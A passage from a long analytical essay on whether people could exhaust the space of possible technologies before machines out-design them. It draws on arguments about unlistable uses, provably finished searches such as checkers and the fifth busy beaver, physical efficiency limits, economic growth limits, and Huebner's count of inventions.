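2. The uses have no natural order, unlike the whole numbers.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that its corners will open a coconut.
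4. So no procedure can list all the uses of an object or, in general, find a new one.

*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) draws the same conclusion from the first two steps alone. In *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014), Kauffman extends the conclusion to the economy and culture and calls the number of uses infinite. By 2021 he and Roli were asking how anyone would know whether the number was infinite, and they settled on "indefinite".

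The last step doesn't follow from the others. Possible texts have no natural order of usefulness either, but a computer could print them all alphabetically, and every use that anyone will ever describe would appear somewhere in the output. Nobody has a way to pick out the true descriptions. The symbols for a new use can exist before the use does, though Kauffman and Roli would dispute this. A scribe in 1265 had the letters to spell "short circuit" but no idea what it meant, so the list would have been no more use to him than Borges's library.

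On a weaker reading, the argument is that people can't know in advance what an object will be useful for. This is more plausible and bears directly on the capability sense of "exhaust". However, most new uses add nothing important, since people can already wedge doors and spear fish with other things. To keep the search going, a new use would have to provide an important capability that no existing artefact provided.

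Kauffman and Roli give biological examples of such uses, including feathers, which evolved to regulate temperature and later made flight possible. The screwdriver gained its electrical use because other people had invented electrical equipment, and any large change in technology could give old artefacts important new uses in the same way. Nobody could therefore list all the important capabilities today and then work through the list. But that doesn't show that there will always be another one to find, because people could eventually find them all without having predicted them.

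Kauffman and Roli argue against settling for an approximate theory. They say that nobody knows the full range of possible outcomes, so nobody can assign probabilities to them or estimate the size of the error. If they are right, their argument also undermines any estimate of the share of possible technology that people have already found. *Biocosmology* (2022) is more cautious. It says that writing predictive laws for the growth of biological complexity is at least a "pragmatic impossibility", and notes that some people think it is impossible even in principle. Even a practical impossibility would prevent an inventor from using such laws to plan a search.

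In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) apply the same argument to machines. They argue that organisms can identify and exploit new affordances but algorithms can't, so artificial general intelligence is impossible with the present algorithmic approach. *Naturalizing relevance realization* similarly argues that no algorithm can completely capture how an organism judges what is relevant to it. According to the notes for the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger still regards this kind of judgment as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. If this is right, machines might never surpass people, which would support the human-first claim, but people would also always have more uses to find, which would weaken it.

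The conclusion about machines is the weaker part of the case. A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objects that a system that learns doesn't need to be given a list of uses beforehand. Its writer claims no technical knowledge of AI, but the objection is reasonable. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of creative tool use, has a model generate six uses for one part of an object, one for normal conditions and five for emergencies, and describe when each would fail. The prompt contains no list of uses to choose from. The model could still be recombining uses that people had described before, so this doesn't settle whether it can find one that is new to the world. But Roli and colleagues need to show that no algorithm ever could. The fact that nobody can write a complete list doesn't show that, because people find new uses without one.

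### Knowing that a search is over

Even if people had found everything worth finding, they might have no way of knowing it. Mathematicians have made this problem precise for computer programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because any program that produces them is unlikely to be much shorter than the list itself.

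Suppose a programmer has written a 500-character program that prints a certain table, and she wants to be sure that no shorter program would do the same. There are finitely many shorter programs, so she could try running them all. But some will keep running, and one that has printed nothing after a year might print the table the next day or never stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell in every case whether a program will stop.

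No cleverer method can get around this. Suppose somebody wrote a certifier, a program that could work out the length of the shortest program for any data. A second program could then use the certifier to go through all possible data in order and print the first item that no program under a million characters can produce. If the certifier and the extra instructions together took up 50,000 characters, then a program of 50,000 characters would have printed something that no program under a million characters can print. This is a contradiction, so the certifier can't exist. (If the certifier were longer than a million characters, a larger number would give the same result.)

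Programmers can therefore prove that a better program exists by writing it, but they have no general way to prove that none exists, though they sometimes can in particular cases. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that, from any fixed set of axioms, one can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest for their output.

Engineers can avoid the difficulty in theory by setting a time limit. If they wanted the shortest program that prints the table within an hour, they could take every program shorter than the best one known and run each for an hour. But with 100 possible characters, there are about 10^1000 programs of up to 500 characters, which is far too many to run. Engineers also rarely need the shortest program, since a slightly longer one works just as well. The result matters more to anyone who wants to claim that a piece of software can't be improved. Usually their only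 evidence would be that nobody had found an improvement for a long time, which is much weaker than a proof. Machines that searched for better programs would have the same problem.

### Checkers

People have nevertheless provably finished searching some small spaces. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that they had solved checkers, known in Britain as draughts. The game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

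Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but the proof needed only about 10^14 calculations, one for every 5 million positions. The researchers avoided most of the work in two ways. First, they calculated the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions, so that a search could stop when it reached one of them. Second, to show that a player could always avoid losing, they had to consider every reply by the opponent but find only one good move for the player in each position, so they could ignore the player's other moves. They therefore know how to play perfectly from the start of the game, but not the correct result of every possible position.

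The project took 18 years, using about 200 desktop computers at its peak and about 50 at other times. Computers did practically all the calculation, but people chose the problem and devised the method, so the discovery counts as human. However, machines surpassed people at checkers about a decade before anyone completed the search. Schaeffer's program Chinook won the human-machine world title in 1994, after the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness, and it was soon stronger than any human player.

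### The fifth busy beaver

A *Turing machine* is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of instructions. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of internal states could run on a blank tape if it eventually stopped. The longest-running such machine is called the *busy beaver*. No procedure can find it for every number of states, because anyone who knew the longest possible run could wait that long to see whether a machine would ever stop, and no procedure can determine that for every machine.

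For machines with five states and two symbols, the answer is 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved this in 2024. Each machine has ten instructions and each instruction has 21 options, so there are 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, possible machines. The collaborators reduced this to 181,385,789, about one in 92,000, by removing duplicates. They filled in an instruction only when a machine reached it, since instructions it never reaches make no difference, and they counted machines that differed only in the names of their states as one.

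They then had to show that each remaining machine either stopped within 47,176,870 steps or ran forever. An ordinary computer can run that many steps quickly, so checking that a machine stops is easy. To show that a machine would never stop, they wrote programs called deciders, most of which look for a set of situations that the machine can't leave and in which it never stops. The deciders dealt with all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

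The collaborators wrote the final proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof runs in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Computers did nearly all the checking, but people had spent decades working out what to check. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning machine in 1989, and proving that no other machine could beat it took another 35 years. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left 43 machines unresolved, but its 6,000 lines of undocumented code made his results hard to verify. The online collaboration began in 2022 and involved hundreds of people, and most contributors worked outside universities.

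The long delay between finding the best machine and proving that it was the best shows how hard it can be to know that a search is over. Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. The collaborators also found behaviour that they compare to deep-sea life, because people discovered it only by exploring. For example, some machines count in a system based on the Fibonacci numbers. Nobody had to foresee these behaviours to finish the search, which is some evidence against assuming that unpredictable discoveries are endless.

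### From closed spaces to invention

Inventors don't have a complete list of possible machines to work through. The busy beaver researchers could list every five-state machine at the start and prove that they had left none out, because a few lines of text define them all. They also had a single question that stayed the same for 62 years, whereas new fuels, materials or needs could change what counts as a useful engine before anyone finished searching for every one.

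Testing is also much faster in mathematics. If each of the 181 million machines had needed a day's work in a laboratory, a thousand laboratories would have taken almost 500 years to test them all. A new drug may need years of trials, and even then its developers can't be certain that it has no rare side effects. It is also harder to be certain which designs can be skipped. The checkers researchers could ignore most positions because the rules guaranteed that they wouldn't affect the result. An engineer who ignores an unpromising family of designs is usually relying on judgment, which could turn out to be wrong if someone finds, say, a new way of exchanging heat.

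Finishing one space is also little guide to whether the next can be finished. After similar pruning, there are about 33 billion six-state machines to examine, only about 180 times as many as with five states. By 2025 the collaborators still had about 1,214 of them to settle. One, which they call Antihydra, runs forever only if a certain sequence of whole numbers never contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. They are almost certain that it does run forever, but the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard unsolved problem. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke about Brady, that nobody will ever prove the six-state value. For 748 states, mathematicians have already shown that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, isn't strong enough to prove the value.

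## Physical limits and how close technology stands to them

Physicists can calculate how well the best possible engine could perform, even though nobody can list every design. Physical limits are therefore the most direct evidence on whether people could find every important capability. Some technologies are already very close to their limits, while computing is millions of times below one of its own.

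### Engines and motors

The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit for heat engines in 1824. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cooler. The largest share of the heat it can turn into work is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvin.

The best gas-fired power stations convert about 64 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, using the exhaust from a gas turbine to boil water for a steam turbine. They burn gas at about 1,600°C (1,873 K) and release heat to surroundings at about 15°C (288 K). Carnot's formula limits the efficiency of any engine working between those temperatures to about 85 per cent, so even a perfect engine would get only about a third more electricity from the same fuel. The real gap is smaller, because the formula applies to heat that all arrives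 at the highest temperature, and the gas cools as it gives up heat.

Engineers can raise the Carnot limit by finding materials that survive hotter gas. They can also avoid it by using fuel cells, which have other thermodynamic limits.

Electric motors are much closer to their physical limit. Nothing in physics prevents a motor from turning all its electricity into motion, so the limit is 100 per cent efficiency. The engineering company ABB announced in 2025 that a motor it had built for an Indian steel plant was 99.13 per cent efficient. According to Control Global's *ABB motor sets new world record by achieving 99.13% energy efficiency* (2025), the company's previous record was 99.05 per cent, in 2017. The share of electricity wasted therefore fell from 0.95 to 0.87 per cent in eight years, and a perfect motor would save less than 1 per cent of the electricity this one uses.

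Such small gains can still be worth paying for. ABB's *Top Industrial Efficiency* puts the company's standard large motors at about 98.5 per cent efficiency. ABB expects the 56-megawatt record motor to save the steel plant about $6 million over 25 years and to recover its extra cost in just over three months. The same engineering would never pay for itself in a kitchen blender. The economic limit on a motor's efficiency therefore depends on its size, even though the physical limit is the same for all motors.

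### Solar cells

In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a solar cell with a single junction, meaning one light-absorbing material that separates electric charges. Such a material absorbs only light above a certain energy. Lower-energy light passes through, and any energy above the threshold turns into heat. Lowering the threshold lets the material absorb more light but also increases the energy lost as heat, so even the best compromise can convert only 33.7 per cent of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity.

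Silicon is not quite the best compromise, and a paper cited in *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025* puts the limit for silicon cells at 29.4 per cent. Bellini (2026), in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, reports that a German institute has confirmed an efficiency of 28.29 per cent for a cell from the Chinese manufacturer Longi, which leaves about 1.1 percentage points to gain. Gallium arsenide suits sunlight better but is much more expensive. It has reached about 29 per cent, nearly five points below the Shockley–Queisser limit.

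Laboratory records also overstate how close the technology is to being finished, because the efficiency of a tiny cell may not carry over to a full-size panel. Cells made of perovskite, a newer, potentially cheap class of material, have reached 28.0 per cent, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). But that cell had an area of only 0.05 square centimetres, and a perovskite panel of 0.72 square metres reached 19.3 per cent.

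The Shockley–Queisser limit of 33.7 per cent applies only to solar cells with one junction. Engineers have already passed it by stacking two materials that absorb different parts of the sunlight. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) gives a limit of up to 43 per cent for this kind of tandem cell, 7.5 points above what LONGi's cell achieved. More layers would raise the limit further, to nearly 70 per cent for an infinite stack in ordinary sunlight.

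### Communication

Claude Shannon found the limit for communication in 1948. A channel with bandwidth B, the range of frequencies it can carry, can transmit at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second without errors, where S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise. A radio channel one megahertz wide, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, can carry about 10 million bits per second. Doubling the signal's power raises this to only about 11 million, while doubling the bandwidth doubles it if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

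Shannon proved that codes approaching this limit exist, but he didn't give a practical one. A code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that used blocks of 10 million bits and worked within 0.04 decibels of the limit. It needed less than 1 per cent more power than the theoretical minimum. On this measure, codes for long messages have had almost no room to improve for 25 years. Codes for short messages can't get as close to the limit.

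Engineers can still make communication faster by improving the channel itself, since Shannon's formula does not limit bandwidth or signal strength. Even with a nearly perfect code, a telephone line is slower than an optical fibre.

### Vinding on efficiency ceilings

The philosopher Magnus Vinding notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric pumps and motors are around 90 per cent efficient and that the best solar panels exceed 40 per cent. Such technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient, and he thinks many "can at most be marginally improved". For example, a motor that is 90 per cent efficient could deliver at most 11 per cent more work from the same electricity.

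His solar figure is too high for ordinary panels. pv magazine gives 34.4 per cent as the 2026 record for any panel that doesn't concentrate sunlight, although some cells exceed 40 per cent under concentrated light. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a panel at 34.4 per cent still cannot improve even threefold.

Vinding is arguing against an explosion in economic growth, but his point also supports part of the claim that people could exhaust the space of possible technologies before machines out-design them. Human engineers took about 200 years to bring electric motors from the first laboratory models to over 99 per cent efficiency. If every important capability had a limit this close, people could plausibly reach all of those limits before machines became better designers.

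However, the efficiency of a component can be a poor guide to how much the whole system can still improve. Suppose a motor that is 90 per cent efficient drives a pump that pushes water through a narrow pipe. A perfect motor would save 10 per cent of the electricity. Doubling the pipe's diameter would cut the energy lost to friction by about 97 per cent at the same flow, because in fast-flowing water this loss falls roughly with the fifth power of the diameter.

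Vinding also thinks that progress in computing is slowing. He argues that *Moore's law*, originally a regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is coming to an end and that other hardware may not replace silicon. But progress can slow while a physical limit is still far away, and the calculated limits leave far more room for improvement in computing than in motors.

### Landauer's limit and computer chips

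In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit can produce heat. The laws of physics preserve information at the smallest scale, so a bit erased from one part of a computer's memory must move either to another part or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses no information, because it can be reversed. But an AND operation takes two bits and returns one, so its result usually doesn't reveal what the inputs were.

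Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, reasons as follows:

1. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule.
2. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers returns one 8-bit number, so it erases at least 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10.
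3. Chips could therefore perform up to 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.
4. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13, so they could improve by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Forethought puts the remaining room for improvement at about 6 orders of magnitude. It cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch that the current kind of chip could improve about 200-fold, or a little over 2 orders of magnitude. The other 4 would need a kind of chip that nobody has developed. The assumption that a chip erases only 10 bits per operation is also generous. If a real chip had to erase 1,000, the remaining room would shrink by 2 orders of magnitude.

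Landauer's limit could also underestimate how efficient computers can become. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible operations, so in principle it need not erase anything. Landauer's limit therefore applies only to computers that discard information, just as the Shockley–Queisser limit applies only to solar cells with one junction. Lloyd notes that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than conventional ones, but any practical computer must still correct errors, and doing so produces heat.

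At one doubling every two years, chips would take about 43 years to improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude. People might manage that without help, but they would have to keep up that pace through the 4 orders of magnitude for which they don't yet have a suitable technology.

### How far AI software could improve

Forethought also estimates that better software for training, the process by which an AI system learns from data, could do as much for AI as about 12 orders of magnitude more computing power. The estimate starts from the assumption that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought guesses that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29 operations, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model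 would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person, which gives 5 orders of magnitude.

The rest comes from assuming that learning could be much more efficient than it is in people. People spend little of their lives studying, they often study poor material, and their brains evolved without foresight and under biological constraints. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that these shortcomings add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is then 9 to 15, and 12 is just the midpoint.

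The top of this range is a million times the bottom, and no law of physics sets either end. Landauer's limit would hold even for a chip nobody has imagined, whereas the software estimate depends on how a brain compares with a computer. Forethought acknowledges that a model's operations might be more or less useful than a brain's. It calls the document a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

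Even 9 orders of magnitude would be far more room for improvement than motors or solar cells have left, and this unevenness weakens the claim that people could finish first. The technologies that people have nearly finished do little to help machines design things, while improving the technology with the most room left would make machines better designers. People trying to finish that technology would therefore probably create machines that out-design them along the way. Forethought expects AI systems to do much of this work.

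### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd calculated a limit for computers without assuming anything about how they work. A physical system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change from one state to a clearly different one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, and dividing the work among many processors does not change the total.

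He applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10^16 joules, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He estimated that it could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, based on the number of states that this much energy can take in a litre of space. This limit is similar in kind to the Bekenstein bound.

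A computer at Lloyd's limit would be impractical. All its matter would have turned into radiation at more than 500 million degrees, and Lloyd remarks that packaging alone makes it unlikely that anyone will reach the limit. Even if the computer made fewer than one error in 10 billion operations, correcting its errors would release about 4 × 10^26 watts of heat, roughly the output of the sun. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second, 10 billion times fewer than the limit, but wouldn't require an explosion.

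Around the turn of the century, Lloyd assumed that an ordinary computer performed about 10^10 operations per second. The ultimate laptop was about 40 orders of magnitude faster, or 133 doublings. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would match it in about 266 years, which Lloyd rounds to 250. They would reach the limit for ordinary matter in 200 years. Lowering the limit by a factor of 10 billion shortens the time by only about 66 years, so the date depends much more on the rate of doubling than on the exact limit.

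Lloyd's 250 years is how long steady doubling could continue before computers reached the physical limit. He thought it highly unlikely that doubling would last that long, and called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". If progress slows, people will take longer to reach the limit, and may never reach it.

*The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) describes similar calculations. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power at this rate for more than about 600 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light. The physicist Tom Murphy assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century. People would then need solar panels on all the world's land in less than 350 years, all the sun's energy in about 1,350 years, and the energy of every star in the galaxy in about 2,500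 years.

### Growth and the atoms in the galaxy

Robin Hanson, who expects the value of new discoveries to run out within a million years, made a similar calculation for the whole economy in *Limits to growth* (2009). He argues that growth at the present rate cannot last another 10,000 years. An economy that doubles every 15 years would grow by a factor of about 10^200 in that time. The galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

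Bryan Caplan had suggested that virtual reality might let living standards keep rising. In his response, Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), he asked readers to imagine a universe containing only one person and an excellent virtual-reality machine in which that person is a god. His example suggests that a life could become enormously better without using many more atoms. Hanson doubted that virtual experiences could be worth enough to make up the difference.

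Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes the calculation with slower growth of 2 per cent a year. The economy would then double about every 35 years, and in 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. He estimates that the galaxy contains 5.4 × 10^69 atoms by dividing a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times the sun's, by the mass of a hydrogen atom. This is probably too many, because other atoms are heavier. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

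Some readers objected that people could keep creating more valuable things without using more material. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that this is conceivable, since one experience that somebody valued at 10^85 dollars would be enough. But someone indifferent to risk who valued it that highly would gladly accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If there were a person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, they would probably all lose.

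Karnofsky then supposes, more generously, that the best second of somebody's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a year of such seconds. About 9,150 years from now, 2 per cent annual growth would require the economy to produce that much value. (He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only a little over a century.) After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times more valuable.

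Karnofsky says he never intended this as a mathematical proof. His main point is that growth at the present rate has lasted only a couple of hundred years, so there is little reason to expect it to last another 10,000. A comment on the EA Forum version of *This Can't Go On* relays a more technical doubt that the philosopher Toby Ord raised in 2009. If a region of space can take only finitely many distinguishable states, which Ord calls a conjecture, one of them must be the most valuable, but nobody knows how valuable it is.

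The calculation makes it very hard to believe that inventions will keep adding 2 per cent a year to the economy for 10,000 years. This supports the idea that the supply of inventions worth their cost is limited, at least for beings who value roughly what people value now. But it leaves thousands of years for machines to surpass people. Karnofsky thinks that advanced AI could make growth much faster. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. In either case, machines would be doing much of the inventing.

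### Hollow-core fibre

Optical fibres show how easily people can mistake the limit of one approach for the limit of what they want to do. A fibre carries information as light, some of which is lost along the way. At a loss of 0.14 decibels per kilometre, about 3 per cent of the light's power disappears in each kilometre, and only 4 per cent remains after 100 kilometres.

The lowest loss achieved in solid glass fibres fell from 0.154 decibels per kilometre in 1985 to 0.1396 in 2024, an improvement of about 9 per cent in four decades. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) gives the limit as roughly 0.14, because tiny irregularities in the glass scatter the light. Researchers spent decades looking for a more transparent glass without success. In 2015, an observer could reasonably have concluded from the field's track record and its physics that it was finished.

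*Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* (Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues, 2025) reported that sending the light through air had reduced the loss to 0.091 decibels per kilometre. The fibre has a hollow core about 29 micrometres wide. Glass tubes surround the core, each with two smaller tubes nested inside. The tubes' walls are about 0.5 micrometres thick, which makes them reflect the light back into the core. Very little light touches the glass, so scattering there causes little loss. After 100 kilometres, about 12 per cent of the light remains, three times as much as in the best solid fibre.

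Guiding waves through a hollow tube is an older idea than low-loss glass fibre. In the middle of the twentieth century, Bell Labs sent high-frequency radio waves through metal pipes with a loss of about 0.5 decibels per kilometre, but the pipes were costly and hard to install, and engineers abandoned them for those reasons in the 1970s. In the late 1990s and 2000s, researchers made hollow glass fibres that confined light with a honeycomb of holes, but their loss never fell below 1 decibel per kilometre. Francesco Poletti proposed the nested tubes in 2014. According to *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026), their loss was 0.65 decibels per kilometre in 2019 and 0.174 in 2022. Hollow guides therefore performed worse than solid glass fibre for most of their history before overtaking it.

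This was a human discovery in the sense used here because Petrovich and colleagues, although they used computer models to choose the fibre's dimensions, understood the three causes of loss that the models described: light leaking out through the tubes, scattering from the glass surfaces, and tiny bends in the fibre. They fitted the models to fifteen fibres they had already made.

Engineers haven't yet reached the new design's own limits. *Protection Switching in Hybrid Hollow-Core and Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) gives a loss of 0.04 decibels per kilometre for 2026. Petrovich and colleagues' models predict 0.033 for a core 40 thousandths of a millimetre wide and 0.018 for one of 50, though the wider fibre would be stiffer and need a bend radius of at least 16 centimetres instead of 4.2. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* suggests an ultimate limit of about 0.02 but calls this figure speculative.

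The fibre also raises the Shannon limit for long-distance communication, because a stronger signal arrives and more frequencies can pass. Petrovich and colleagues' fibre keeps its loss below 0.2 decibels per kilometre across 66 terahertz, compared with 26 terahertz for solid glass. A strong signal distorts itself far less in air than in glass, so engineers can use more power. They already had nearly perfect codes for solid-glass fibre, and the better channel gave them more capacity.

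Hollow fibre has almost no room left to improve in speed, though. Light travels about 45 per cent faster through it than through solid glass fibre, and within about 0.03 per cent of its speed in a vacuum. Nobody expects to send a signal faster than light in a vacuum by any means, so this limit applies to signalling in any medium. An engineer can trust it much more than the old 0.14 limit, which was correct for glass but didn't apply to air.

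### Functions without a formula

A physical limit applies only to a function that somebody has already thought of measuring. Carnot's formula gave the builders of steam engines a ceiling on efficiency, but they couldn't have learned from it that a light enough engine would let people fly. The Wright brothers' engine of 1903 mattered because it was powerful for its weight, which Carnot's formula doesn't include, though it was far from the most efficient engine of its time. Similarly, Shannon could calculate how many bits a telephone line would carry, but he couldn't have predicted from this that people would one day use the line to search a library on another continent.

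Engineers also cannot tell from a physical limit how many designs can reach it. They could build many different motors that are 99 per cent efficient, and buyers may gain more from halving a motor's manufacturing cost than from the last 1 per cent of efficiency.

For many important functions, the limit on performance is unknown. Nobody can calculate how effective the best possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease would be, or how far existing drugs fall short of it. The same is true of most ordinary software, whose value depends on what people want to do with it. Researchers in these fields therefore have to use their current rate of progress to estimate how much improvement is still possible.

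## Records of invention and research productivity

If people are running out of things to invent, each new invention should take more effort than the last. Historians have listed important inventions by date, and economists have compared the amount of research with the economic growth that follows. Both kinds of record suggest that invention has become harder, but it is much less clear whether this is because little remains to invent.

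### Huebner's count of inventions

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) gives the most direct estimate of how much people have already invented. Jonathan Huebner worked at a US Navy weapons centre but did this research independently. He concluded that by 2004 people had reached 85 per cent of the economic limit of technology, and projected 90 per cent for 2018 and 95 per cent for 2038.

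Huebner studied the economic limit because he thought people would reach it before the physical one. He gave the example of a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, which is physically possible but not worth its cost. He treated the limit as fixed, although much cheaper digging could make the canal worthwhile.

He made his estimate in four steps:

1. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published list of important events in the history of science and technology, compiled by Bunch and Hellemans.
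2. He divided the number of events in each year by the world's population and called the result the rate of innovation.
3. He fitted a bell-shaped curve to the yearly rates from 1453 to 2003.
4. He multiplied the curve by past and projected population and added up the results over all time. The total was his economic limit.

He chose a bell shape because of a simple model. If the population never changed, he reasoned, the rate would start near zero, rise as people built on earlier inventions, peak halfway to the limit and then fall back towards zero. He assumed that a larger population would make the bell higher and narrower. With the population P in billions and the year t, his best fit was

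r = 15.11 P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 [P^0.3078 (t − 1832)]²)

events per year per billion people. The curve peaks in 1873 at about 16. In 2024 it falls below three, which was the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

Huebner found a similar pattern in US patents. He divided the number of patents granted to US residents each year by the US population, and the result peaked in 1916. It then mostly declined, with a noticeable rise in the 1990s. Patents have the advantage that they can be counted exactly, without anyone having to decide which events are important enough to list.

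### A limit built into the curve

Huebner would have found a limit in almost any data. The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting one to a record of inventions gives a finite total, which can then be used to calculate the share people have reached. Huebner compared the bell curve with only one alternative, endless exponential growth in the rate of innovation. His data clearly don't fit that, but other shapes are possible. If the rate fell during the twentieth century and then settled at five events per year per billion people, the record up to 2003 would look much like Huebner's, but a population of 8 billion would go on producing 40 important events a year indefinitely.

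The peak in 1873 also depends on dividing by population. The world had about 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 6.1 billion in 2000, so Huebner's rate would have fallen by 73 per cent even if the number of important inventions per year had stayed the same throughout the century. Multiplying his fitted rate by the population gives a total that rises from a little over 20 events a year in 1873 to about 41 around 1980, and only then starts to fall.

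Huebner knew that the twentieth century had produced more inventions than the nineteenth. He thought population was a cautious choice of divisor, because world income per head had grown even faster and dividing by that would show a steeper decline. But dividing by anything that grows quickly enough will make invention appear to decline. The total number of inventions is more relevant to whether people could exhaust the space of possible technologies, because the search ends when they have found everything, however many people took part.

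In a published reply, *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), the physicist Theodore Modis argued that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the average person may invent less than before even if the average inventor is as productive as ever. Huebner had looked at patents within a single country partly because of this problem.

The decline Huebner found also depends on which events the list includes. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner noted that some people would count most of these as minor improvements, and that removing such entries would make the decline steeper. That is true of the shuttle entries, but the list could also omit recent inventions whose importance nobody has recognised yet. Historians had more than a century to judge which inventions of the 1870s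 mattered, but only a few years for those of the 1990s.

### Replies and rival counts

Adler (2005) collected several replies to Huebner in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, published in *New Scientist*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the list arbitrary and so the results meaningless. Eric Drexler suggested tracking particular capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and noted that only some had grown exponentially. He also expected nanotechnology to raise progress well above Huebner's curve. Twenty-one years later, nobody has the desktop factories he described, which would build objects atom by atom. He did say they would take many years of research.

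John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, accepted that visible innovation was slowing but thought machines were doing more of the innovating unseen. A modern car, for example, depends on much computation that no historian would list as an invention. Huebner replied that it doesn't matter whether people or machines are the source, because anything that historians of technology don't notice is probably minor. But the source does matter for the claim that people could exhaust the possible technologies first, because if machines were taking over invention, a slowdown in human inventions would not show how much was left to find. However, most of the computation in Smart's example used methods that people had devised, so it still counts as human design.

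Smart also questioned the patent figures. According to *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005), Huebner's series fell by half between 1915 and 1985 and was back to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999. Smart found in newer data that patents per head had reached 95 per cent of the peak. A MetaFilter post, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), describes another of his suggestions, that people may lose interest in developing technology further as it meets more of their needs. People could then stop inventing while many technologies were still possible.

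Despite his criticism, Modis agreed with Huebner that progress could not keep accelerating. He told Adler that the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind. Both thought the rate of progress rises and then falls, but Huebner put people at 85 per cent of the total and Modis at about half.

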